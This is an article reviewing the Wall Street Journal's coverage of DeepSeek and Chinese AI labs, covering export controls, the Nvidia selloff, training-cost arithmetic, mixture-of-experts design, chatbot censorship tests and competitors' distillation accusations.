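# The Wall Street Journal's coverage of DeepSeek and the Chinese AI race

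## The Journal's profiles and tests of DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial-intelligence company based in Hangzhou. It makes large language models, the systems that run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Few people outside the field had heard of it before January 20, 2025, when it released a model called R1. A week later, DeepSeek's iPhone app had passed ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and the chip designer Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

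The Wall Street Journal was writing about DeepSeek before that week and has since followed the company, its Chinese competitors and Huawei's AI chips. The coverage comes from the Journal's newsroom, which is separate from its opinion pages and from sister titles such as Barron's. Some stories rely on interviews and reporters' own trials of the product, some on share prices and technical papers, and others on competitors' allegations or unnamed sources.

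### DeepSeek, High-Flyer and the chip rules

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, came to AI from finance. He earned a master's degree at Zhejiang University in 2010 and five years later co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which uses computer models to choose its trades. Lazarus (2025) reported in the Fortune article *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek...* that the fund's portfolio exceeded $13 billion by the end of 2021.

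High-Flyer bought far more computing power than it needed for trading. The Chinese journalist 于 (2023) described two of its supercomputers in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, which contains Liang's first public interview. The first cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI computing. The second cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs. No more than five companies in China had that many. Liang conceded that a purely quantitative fund would need only a few GPUs and attributed the rest to curiosity.

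In 2023 Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek as a separate company to pursue human-level AI. The venture capitalists he had talked to wanted products and an exit too soon for a lab that put research first, so High-Flyer funded DeepSeek from its own research budget. TechCentral's *Liang Wenfeng built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund rout* (2025) reports that High-Flyer had apologized to its investors for losses and that its assets shrank by more than a third from a peak above $12 billion.

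CSIS calls DeepSeek a subsidiary of High-Flyer, but in 2023 Liang called the fund "one of our funders." The difference mattered little at the time because Liang ran both. He still controls DeepSeek after it took outside money in 2026. *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), a report on changes in the company register by the Chinese technology site IT之家, estimates his stake at about 67 percent.

US export controls determined which chips DeepSeek could buy. The rules of October 2022 barred sales to China of chips that exceeded thresholds for both total processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia could therefore comply by lowering the interconnect speed and leaving the processing power unchanged. As CSIS explains, it blew fuses on A100 chips to slow their links and sold them as the A800, then lightly re-engineered the newer H100 into the H800. Washington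 closed this loophole in October 2023, about ten months after officials had privately recognized it. High-Flyer's supercomputers predated all of these rules.

Chips matter both for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, and it used that model to build R1, a reasoning model. DeepSeek trained R1 to work through a problem in written steps before it answers, and users can watch the steps appear. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output) and run them on their own machines. Journalists, including the Journal's, often call such models "open-source," but ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* points out that this stricter term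 would also require things like the training code, which DeepSeek does not supply.

### What the Journal reported before the selloff

A month before the market reacted to DeepSeek, Huang and Qu (2024) wrote in *China's AI Startups Are Gaining on U.S. Rivals* (print edition, December 27) that Chinese startups were catching up faster than many in the industry had expected. DeepSeek had shown a preview model in November and compared it favorably with o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed only in September. Moonshot AI, a startup backed by the internet companies Alibaba and Tencent, said its own math model came close to o1. Alibaba said one of its experimental models beat the o1 preview on math.

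All of these were companies' claims about their own products, and the reporters treated them that way, noting that the companies had published no papers on the models and that no single agreed test existed. One test used was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. For an outside opinion, the reporters quoted Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI fellow, who said DeepSeek's researchers had "figured it out within a few months." This was one informed person's impression, but it held up well for DeepSeek. R1 came out within weeks with a technical paper, and CSIS reports that researchers at US universities reproduced some of the results.

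The second early article, "Silicon Valley Is Raving About a Made-in-China AI Model," appeared on the eve of the selloff. By January 27 The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, was listing it next to the Journal's report on tumbling chip stocks. The article's most prominent source was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called R1 one of the most impressive breakthroughs he had ever seen. According to a summary by the market-news site investingLive, the article also reported DeepSeek's claim that it had trained V3 on a cluster of just over 2,000 Nvidia chips, compared with tens of thousands for models of similar size.

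Andreessen's enthusiasm is weak evidence of anything except the mood among investors, and the chip count came from DeepSeek. Both were already public, and V3 had been out for a month and R1 for about a week, so the Journal's contribution was to bring the news to readers who owned shares.

### The profile of Liang

The Journal's own newsroom was also still learning about DeepSeek. In *The Guy Behind DeepSeek Blurbed My Book*, a first-person piece in the Journal of January 28, Zuckerman (2025) admits that as of the previous Friday he had never heard of Liang. Liang had written the preface to the Chinese edition of Zuckerman's biography of Jim Simons, the mathematician who founded the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. According to VnExpress' *From gifted student to billionaire CEO*, Liang expressed confidence in the preface that models could predict market prices.

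That preface lends some support to the Journal's full profile of Liang, which opens by saying that some people call him China's Sam Altman, after the head of OpenAI, and others liken him to Simons. *【DeepSeek】DeepSeek創始人梁文鋒的故事*, published by the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, reposts the passage. The Simons comparison is better. Liang modeled his first career on Simons, and in 2023 he told 于 that DeepSeek would not work on applications and would do only "research and exploration," a description that hardly fits OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

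The Journal relied on people who know Liang to describe his character. Colleagues said wealth and fame do not drive him. Lazarus, drawing on the profile, describes a hands-on manager who cares little about clothes, uses formulas to solve problems and loves soccer. Peers also remembered him saying that he wanted to earn the respect of an American-dominated tech world. Colleagues tend to speak kindly of a boss who has just become famous, so these accounts may be too favorable. But the remark about respect fits what Liang had already said publicly in a July 2024 interview, when he complained that Chinese tech had spent thirty years making money and ignoring innovation.

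Another profile from the same week, Woo and Huang's (2025) *How China's DeepSeek Outsmarted US*, printed in the Indian daily Mint, credits DeepSeek's success to young engineers, clever programming and a loophole in the American chip rules. The loophole, the H800, is real. But the article's description of Liang as a boss "with disdain for experience" goes further than the 2023 interview it quotes. Liang told 于 that recent graduates filled most core technical posts and that experienced people reach for the known answer without thinking. He also said that the firm did not deliberately avoid experienced people but cared more about ability.

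### The guide to the other labs

Early in 2025 the Journal published "It's Not Just DeepSeek," a guide to the rest of the field. The summary line that The Wire China reprinted sorts the companies into internet giants and startups, all competing with one another and with US rivals. The division is sensible, and Liang had made it himself in 2023, when he said that big companies can bundle a model with their existing platforms, while startups have to find a way to make money from it. The two groups overlap through investment, since Alibaba and Tencent have both put money into Moonshot.

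Nearly two years on, the main companies stand roughly as follows.

- **Alibaba** makes the Qwen models. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that his company was using Qwen for customer service, as Fortune (2026) recalls.
- **ByteDance**, the owner of TikTok, brought a researcher home from Google and within a year had a video-generation tool that Hollywood studios now use.
- **Moonshot** makes the Kimi models, on which the American startup Cursor built its coding model Composer 2. The German broadcaster DW reports that it plans to list in Hong Kong.
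- **Zhipu**, now Z.AI, listed there in January 2026, the first Chinese AI-model startup to go public.
- **MiniMax** was among the six Chinese companies with a top-ten model in mid-July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models. The ranking captures developers' habits better than it does the wider market.
- **DeepSeek** released its V4 model in April 2026. The Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to The Star's *China's top AI players* (2026).

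The ByteDance and Z.AI entries come from a longer Journal article of summer 2026, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. It is a better guide than the first article. It focuses on people and shows how closely the companies are connected. Z.AI co-founder Tang Jie taught Moonshot founder Yang Zhilin at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tang met Liang in 2023 and told his staff he was impressed by Liang's "different ways of thinking." When R1 came out, one Moonshot investor demanded to know why Yang had not seen it coming. Yang then built DeepSeek's published techniques into his own models, and DeepSeek later adopted a training method that Moonshot had refined.

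One lab's advance quickly becomes available to the others, which the 2025 headline obscures by suggesting a race between separate contestants. That picture also exaggerates DeepSeek's importance as a business. People familiar with Z.AI's operations told the Journal that its annual recurring revenue had reached $1 billion by July 2026, about twice DeepSeek's. Those sources are unnamed and close to Z.AI, so the ratio is best read as approximate.

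### The chatbot test

The Journal tested DeepSeek's chatbot for the article "DeepSeek's Chatbot Works Like Its U.S. Rivals—Until You Ask About Tiananmen." The chatbot handled everyday requests much like ChatGPT. When asked about the Chinese army's killing of protesters in 1989, it deflected or gave a restricted answer in line with the official account, according to a summary in The National CIO Review, *DeepSeek's Chatbot Mirrors ChatGPT*.

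Other testers saw the same behavior. When DW asked about Tiananmen in Chinese and in English, the chatbot began a reply, stopped, and replaced it with a suggestion to talk about something else. It did answer questions about Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. ChinaFile reports that the chatbot said Taiwan is part of China, citing UN documents and Chinese state media, and wrongly added that the United States has acknowledged Beijing's sovereignty there. The company has little choice, because rules China issued in 2023 require such services to "uphold core socialist values."

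The test shows less about the downloadable model than it seems to, because it was run on a hosted service, where censorship can happen in at least two places. The vanishing reply points to one of them. The model had started to answer, and something then removed the text, most likely a filter on DeepSeek's servers. A downloaded copy doesn't include that filter, and researchers have found that running the model locally gets around much of the censorship.

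The other place is the weights. If the training material leans toward official accounts, downloaded copies will too. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* relays only one user's example of a local copy repeating propaganda lines. A more useful study, according to figures in ChinaFile, is one in which three researchers at the University of Southern California put more than 600 politically sensitive questions to R1. The model gave no answer to fewer than 2 percent of them. For over 11 percent, its final answer did not match either the question or its own written reasoning.

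A test that uses only a few famous prompts will therefore tend to make refusal look typical, because Tiananmen is about the most likely subject to trigger a refusal. The more common problem is a fluent answer with a slant that a reader may not notice. The Journal's test established that DeepSeek's app censors, which is the relevant fact for someone deciding whether to install it. A company that runs the weights on its own servers would need something closer to the USC study. It could also use an altered version, such as the one the American search company Perplexity offered within weeks of R1's release, which Perplexity said it had modified to remove the political censorship.

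### Barring DeepSeek from government devices

Lawmakers in Washington worried mostly about data. In February 2025 the Journal was first to report a bill by two House members, Republican Darin LaHood and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, to ban DeepSeek from federally owned devices. Gottheimer told the paper it "should be a no-brainer." *A new bill would ban DeepSeek from government devices* (Confino, 2025) cites as grounds a finding by Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, that concealed code in DeepSeek's website could send user data to a registry belonging to China Mobile, a state-backed carrier that US regulators have shut out since 2019. LaHood went beyond this finding about what the code could do, asserting in a statement that the program does store Americans' data for the Chinese Communist Party's use.

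On March 7, 2025, The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported that the US was likely to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Restrictions came piecemeal. Texas had already become the first state to impose one, and ChinaFile reports that several federal agencies and state governments forbid employees to download or use DeepSeek on official devices. Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic and Taiwan adopted similar policies, and the German government asked Apple and Google to drop the app from their German stores.

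Under its privacy policy, DeepSeek collects and stores personal data in China, which is reason enough to ban the app from officials' phones, regardless of the code Feroot found. The argument is weaker when someone else runs the model. Amazon's cloud division offers a version of R1 and told ChinaFile that it does not share customers' inputs or outputs with model providers. A ban on the app doesn't cover that use, and a ban on everything called DeepSeek would need another justification, such as the bias in the model's weights.

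## Market prices and technical papers on the Nvidia selloff and DeepSeek's costs

Gunjan Banerji, Asa Fitch and Karen Langley reported in a Journal article, republished by To Vima, that Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on Monday, January 27, 2025, in a selloff tied to DeepSeek. The drop erased almost $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any public company. (CSIS's figure of more than $600 billion is slightly too high.) The chip companies Broadcom and Micron each fell more than 10 percent, and the US stock market lost about $1 trillion.

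Anyone can check Nvidia's fall against its closing prices, but the explanation for it is harder to check. The reporters wrote that DeepSeek seemed to have matched a leading OpenAI model with far less computing power, and that future models might therefore need fewer Nvidia chips than investors had expected.

The day's other prices support part of this. Most stocks in the S&P 500 rose, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average gained 0.7 percent. Coca-Cola and Johnson & Johnson rallied, and a scare about the whole economy would probably have hurt them too, so investors were selling AI stocks in particular. Prices can't show whether they were right to sell, or why they waited until that Monday, a month after DeepSeek had published V3's training cost.

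Banerji and colleagues reported a second explanation, that too many people had made the same bet. The seven largest companies made up a record 34 percent of the S&P 500's value. Nvidia's share had grown from 1.1 percent at the end of 2022 to 6.8 percent. The two explanations are compatible, since news can give investors a reason to sell and a crowded market can make the fall steeper.

### How leveraged funds add to a fall

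Some investors owned Nvidia through leveraged funds, which use borrowed money to multiply a stock's daily return. The reporters noted a concern that these funds speed up price moves in the stocks they track, because they have to sell when prices fall and buy when they rise.

Suppose a fund promises double Nvidia's daily return. With $100 of investors' money, it borrows another $100 and holds $200 of stock. After a 17 percent fall, the stock is worth $166. The fund still owes $100, so its investors have $66 left, a loss of 34 percent. (A GraniteShares fund of this kind did lose 34 percent that day.) The fund now holds about two and a half times its investors' money. To get back to double, it must reduce its holding to $132 by selling $34 of stock into a falling market.

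A fund with assets *A* and leverage *L* has to trade *L*(*L* − 1)*rA* after the stock returns *r*. That comes to 2*rA* for a double fund and 6*rA* for a triple fund, so a dollar in a triple fund causes three times as much forced trading. The article mentions a $10 billion Direxion fund that triples an index of chip makers. The fund fell 23 percent, so the index must have fallen a little under 8 percent. If the fund held $10 billion that morning, it had to sell about $4.6 billion of exposure to chip stocks.

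These trades are large, but they don't explain most of the fall. Leveraged funds of all kinds held about $100 billion. Even if all of that had been in double-Nvidia funds, they would have had to sell $34 billion, about 1 percent of what Nvidia was worth the previous Friday. Forced selling can steepen a fall once something else has started it, especially near the close, when funds usually adjust their holdings.

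### Nvidia after the selloff

Nvidia's shares rose almost 9 percent on Tuesday, which left them about 10 percent below Friday's close. The leveraged funds then had to buy back some of what they had just sold. In the example, the investors' $66 grew to about $78. Doubling the two-day loss would have left them with $81, but they lost another $3 because the funds sold low and bought back higher. DeepSeek's costs had not changed overnight, so at least some of Monday's fall probably came from nervous selling and crowded positions.

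Nvidia's later results are a better test of the fear about chip demand. At the time of the selloff, the Journal put Nvidia's earnings over the previous four quarters at more than $63 billion. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) that Nvidia had earned $65.3 billion in one quarter, on revenue of $115.8 billion.

This doesn't prove that cheaper models helped Nvidia, because sales might have grown as fast without DeepSeek. But by late 2026 it was clear that anyone who had sold because they expected chip demand to shrink soon had been wrong. The Journal's article had included counterarguments from Joseph Amato, chief investment officer at the fund manager Neuberger Berman, who said that cheaper models could spread more widely, and from Nvidia, which pointed out that running models takes many chips too. Reasoning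 models strengthen Nvidia's point, since they may write thousands of words before they answer.

### Where the $5.6 million comes from

Banerji and colleagues wrote that by some estimates DeepSeek had needed only "around $5 million worth of chips" to train an earlier model. This is wrong because the figure came from DeepSeek itself and is the price of using chips, not buying them.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming that DeepSeek's H800 chips rent for $2 per GPU-hour. Training on each trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes) took 180,000 GPU-hours, so V3's 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million. Teaching the model to handle longer documents added 119,000 GPU-hours and the final tuning added 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, the work would take about 57 days.

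Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek r1* repeats the calculation for the main stage and also gets about $5.3 million. It uses DeepSeek's own numbers, so it confirms the arithmetic but not the inputs.

The technical report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, some of which appear in its appendix. In one, DeepSeek trained a model of about 230 billion parameters twice on roughly 0.9 trillion tokens, once with less precise numbers and once with the older format, to check that the lower precision would work. If that model used 21 billion parameters per token, as another DeepSeek test model of the same size did, the two runs together took about 7 percent as much computation as training V3. DeepSeek must have run many more tests, and the figure also excludes any that failed.

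DeepSeek also used output from an early model in the R1 series for V3's final tuning. The 5,000 GPU-hours it lists for this stage are far too few to include making that model.

The figure also leaves out salaries and most of the cost of the chips. Hourly rent covers only a small part of a chip's price, but DeepSeek needed a whole cluster before it could start. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million, excluding servers and networking. The Journal reported part of this caveat on the day of the selloff, when Bernstein Research analyst Stacy Rasgon pointed out that the $5 million ignored research and experimentation.

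The $5.576 million is also the cost of V3, but the model that had alarmed investors was R1. The reporters correctly wrote that nobody outside DeepSeek knew how much computing power R1 had taken.

### What R1 cost

DeepSeek gave that number in September 2025, when the journal Nature published its paper on R1. The January version of the paper had not included it, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The latest version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) breaks the cost down, again at $2 an hour. Most of the money went to R1-Zero, an experimental model that came before R1.

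| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, all stages | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The hours match the hardware DeepSeek describes. It used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1.

The $294,000 in the headline is the sum of the last three stages and covers only turning an existing model into a reasoning model. The base model cost roughly $6 million more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. CTV News reported the $294,000 alongside a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million. The cost of V3, the base model, is a closer match for Altman's figure, but he didn't say what his figure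 included, so the true gap could be much narrower than those two numbers suggest.

### The librarian who hadn't read all the books

Two days after the selloff, Woo and Huang tried to explain in the Journal how DeepSeek had built its model so cheaply. They compared the model to a librarian who has not read all the books and consults experts by subject. The analogy is easy to remember, but its first half is wrong and its second half is only loosely right.

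DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, close to the 15 trillion or so that Meta used for Llama 3.1, the largest open-weight American model of the time. But DeepSeek saved money by using only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters, about 5.5 percent, for each token. The largest Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3. Meta's model card lists its training time as 30.84 million GPU-hours, also 11 times V3's. The match is partly luck, because the companies' chips and number formats differed, but it suggests that most of the saving came from using fewer parameters per token.

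The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a mixture-of-experts design. V3 has 61 layers, and 58 of them each contain 256 small networks called experts, plus one shared expert that handles every token. In each of these 58 layers, a component called the router scores how well a token fits each of the 256 experts. The eight with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the better fits. The next layer then chooses from its own 256 experts. Across the 58 layers, the routers select 464 experts for each token, and the next token in the same sentence may go to different ones.

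The router and the experts learn together during training, and DeepSeek didn't assign the experts subjects such as cooking. Workload also influences which experts the router chooses. If an expert receives too many tokens, the training software slightly lowers its score in the next round of selection, and it raises the score of an expert that receives too few. Without some correction of this kind, a few experts could get most of the work while the chips holding the others sat idle.

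Subjects can still emerge, and researchers disagree about how far they do.

- Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, tested R1 itself. They gave it about 1,000 pairs of sentences that shared a word. R1 used more of the same experts when the word had the same meaning in both sentences than when the meanings differed, and the gap was larger than in two older models from the French company Mistral.
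- Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, labeled hundreds of experts in other models and found that they do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. They reject the idea of an expert for a broad field like biology.
- Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, come closest to the librarian. In one layer of an Alibaba Qwen model, they found groups of experts for code, mathematics and text formatting. Within the code group, one expert dealt mainly with Java and another with web pages.
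- Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, are the most skeptical. They argue that the router simply sends tokens with similar internal representations to similar experts, and that the resulting patterns mostly resist human interpretation. In the deeper layers of the models they studied, unrelated texts activated nearly the same experts.

The disagreement is partly about method. Zhuo and colleagues measured how much each expert contributes to a layer's output, while many earlier studies only counted how often the router picked it. An expert that the router picks often may still contribute little. On the evidence so far, some experts do have something like a subject, usually a narrow one. Only Olson and colleagues looked at a DeepSeek model, and they tested the meanings of words, not fields of knowledge.

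The analogy also leaves out the training that made R1 good at mathematics. DeepSeek started with V3's base model and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a reward strengthens whatever works. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked the final result, and as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. (There was also a reward for using the right format, which the example below ignores.)

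The software then compared each answer with the rest of the group of 16 by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If four of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the four correct ones. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing about correctness from that group.

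This method doesn't require people to write example solutions, and it takes little computing power. A common alternative trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how good an answer will be. The supplement to the Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explains that comparing answers within a group makes this second model unnecessary.

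R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent during training, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Its answers grew longer, and it began to correct itself. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so for R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples at the start and about 800,000 more later, with reinforcement learning after each set. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same exam, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1.

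This evidence shows that DeepSeek's published methods account for much of the low cost, but it does not rule out the rival explanation that the company saved money by training on the outputs of American models.

### The H800 window and the chips DeepSeek didn't list

The loophole that Woo and Huang described stayed open for a year, from October 2022 to October 2023. Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023, so it had about seven months to sell the chip.

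The article also credited "clever programming shortcuts," much of which dealt with the H800's slow links. The experts in each layer were spread over 64 GPUs in eight machines, so tokens were constantly moving between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* estimates that this traffic would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that ran the two at the same time. They limited each token to four machines and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data. They also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. In tests, this changed the model's error by less than 0.25 percent.

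The article also reported that some people suspected DeepSeek had more chips than it had disclosed. It certainly had more than 2,048, because High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls, and *DeepSeek-R1* confirms that the company used A100s for trial runs with a smaller model.

Extra chips wouldn't make the figure for V3 false, though, since it counts the hours of one training run. Those hours are plausible without a hidden cluster. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second on each chip. The H800's advertised maximum is nearly three times as high for 16-bit numbers and almost six times as high for 8-bit ones, though DeepSeek still needed good engineering to reach 340 trillion.

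Estimates of how many chips DeepSeek has in total are much less certain. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC on January 23, 2025 that he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China. He gave no evidence, and his company's customers included DeepSeek's American competitors.

A week later the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis published a more careful estimate in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025). Its total was also about 50,000 chips, but that covered Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a weaker chip that was still legal to sell to China. The firm estimated that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total. It relied on its own industry research and published no purchase records. If the estimate was right, most of DeepSeek's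 chips were legal purchases, and the suspicion of smuggling applies only to the 10,000 H100s, for which there was no public proof.

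## Competitors' claims that DeepSeek distilled their models

Two days after the selloff, OpenAI suggested another reason for DeepSeek's low costs, saying it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. The Journal covered both this claim and a similar one, with figures, that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, made a year later.

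### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer uses a strong model (the teacher) to improve another one (the student). The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, throws out bad answers, such as math solutions with the wrong result, and trains the student on the rest. Training adjusts the student's parameters until it tends to answer similar prompts much as the teacher did.

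The original method gave the student more to learn from. Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research center and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, traces it to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). As the legal research group LawAI explains, the student traditionally learned from the probabilities the teacher gave every possible output. Asked to name the capital of Australia, a teacher might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent and Melbourne 1 percent. A student trained on these numbers also learns which wrong answers are nearly right, which it couldn't learn from the text "Canberra" alone.

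Outside customers normally get only the teacher's text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely words, so the accusations against DeepSeek are mainly about text. A developer can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers, with the scores guiding the student's reinforcement learning. Neither method copies the teacher's parameters. Toner told the senators that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training but can't reproduce a whole model.

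*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. DeepSeek trained them on the 800,000 or so examples it had used to train R1, three-quarters of them math and code. For the reasoning problems, an intermediate version of R1 had written several answers to each prompt, and DeepSeek had kept only correct ones that were reasonably easy to read. The examples totaled about 4.3 billion tokens, equal to 0.03 percent of the text in V3's main training run.

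After distillation, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A Qwen model of the same size scored only 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 percent, three times the score of OpenAI's general model GPT-4o. These large gains show why a company might be tempted to distill a rival's model. The scores also depended heavily on the model being trained, since all the distilled models learned from the same examples.

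### What the Journal reported in January 2025

The Wall Street Journal's *Why ‘Distillation’ Has Become the Scariest Word for AI Companies* (2025), by Miles Kruppa and Deepa Seetharaman, reported OpenAI's January 29 statement that it had seen indications that DeepSeek had distilled the models behind ChatGPT. The reporters added that OpenAI's terms of service bar customers from using its AI to develop rival products, and that DeepSeek had not answered their emails.

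OpenAI said only that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled" its models, according to The Hill's *OpenAI investigating whether DeepSeek improperly obtained data*. A spokesperson said developers can use distillation to improve their own applications, but not to build competing products. OpenAI was therefore alleging a possible breach of contract.

The Journal's article went further than OpenAI did. Its opening says DeepSeek "used" distillation and presents this as the way the company reached the top ranks. In support, the article mentions that DeepSeek had acknowledged using distillation on open-source models from Meta and Alibaba, and adds that developers of such models usually allow this. *DeepSeek-R1* describes those models as the students, trained on output from DeepSeek's own model, whereas the article makes them sound like the teachers. The article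 is right that DeepSeek had also used one of its own models to train another, but this has no bearing on OpenAI's complaint.

The article also quotes Ali Ghodsi, head of the data company Databricks, who compared distillation to interviewing Einstein for a couple of hours and leaving with almost as much knowledge of physics. The comparison holds only if the interviewer is already a good physicist, because distillation needs a capable starting model. The article also cites a reasoning model that Berkeley researchers built for $450 by distilling one of Alibaba's. Like the $294,000 for R1, that sum excludes the cost of the starting model.

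David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models. O'Brien and Chan (2025), in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?*, noted that neither Sacks nor OpenAI had disclosed specific evidence. OpenAI published no account records, prompts or matching passages.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) made the most specific claim. In the fall of 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, the paid interface that connects its models to other software. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek. The timing fits, because DeepSeek previewed its reasoning model that November, two months after OpenAI's o1. But Bloomberg's sources were unnamed, the link to DeepSeek was tentative, and nobody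 showed that the data was used to train R1.

o1 was also harder to distill because OpenAI hid its full reasoning from users. Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that the step-by-step answers might still be enough to help train a rival, but that without DeepSeek's internal data, OpenAI would struggle to prove this had happened.

### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek gave a fuller answer when Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025. Scientific American reports that DeepSeek clarified what kinds of data it had trained on after comments from the journal's reviewers. In its replies to the reviewers, which Nature released with the paper, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

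*DeepSeek-R1* says V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it didn't include such text on purpose.

Reinforcement learning needs a model that already gets some answers right, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Science News. The magazine noted that V3's base model might have been good at guessing answers partly because of the text DeepSeek had scraped.

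DeepSeek tested reinforcement learning on an Alibaba math model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI previewed o1, so the model can't have been trained on o1's answers. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 exam, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own tuned version. The method can therefore teach some reasoning without using o1's answers. The test doesn't rule out training on answers from older OpenAI models, and the score is far below R1's.

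R1-Zero is better evidence for DeepSeek, because it came close to R1's score without training on any worked solutions after the base model. If DeepSeek described that training accurately, copied o1 answers can't explain much of R1's score on this exam, unless they were in V3's training data. But outsiders have to take the description largely on trust, because a model's parameters don't include a record of its training data. DeepSeek says it gave the training examples to the reviewers, but the revised paper still has the placeholder "xxx" where the address for the public release should be.

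### The accusations of 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI took its complaint to the House committee on competition with China. Seetharaman, who had co-written the Journal's article a year earlier, covered the complaint for Reuters with Arámburo. They reported that OpenAI told lawmakers that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation. These claims were more definite than the "indications" of 2025, but the evidence still came from OpenAI's own review, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

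The letter was largely about new activity. Taipei Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's story, reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using the outputs to train R1's successor. Even so, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, responded that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek." By April the claim about R1 had become firmer, although no proof had been published. The policy analyst Mahmood told the committee as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data, but external data need not come from OpenAI.

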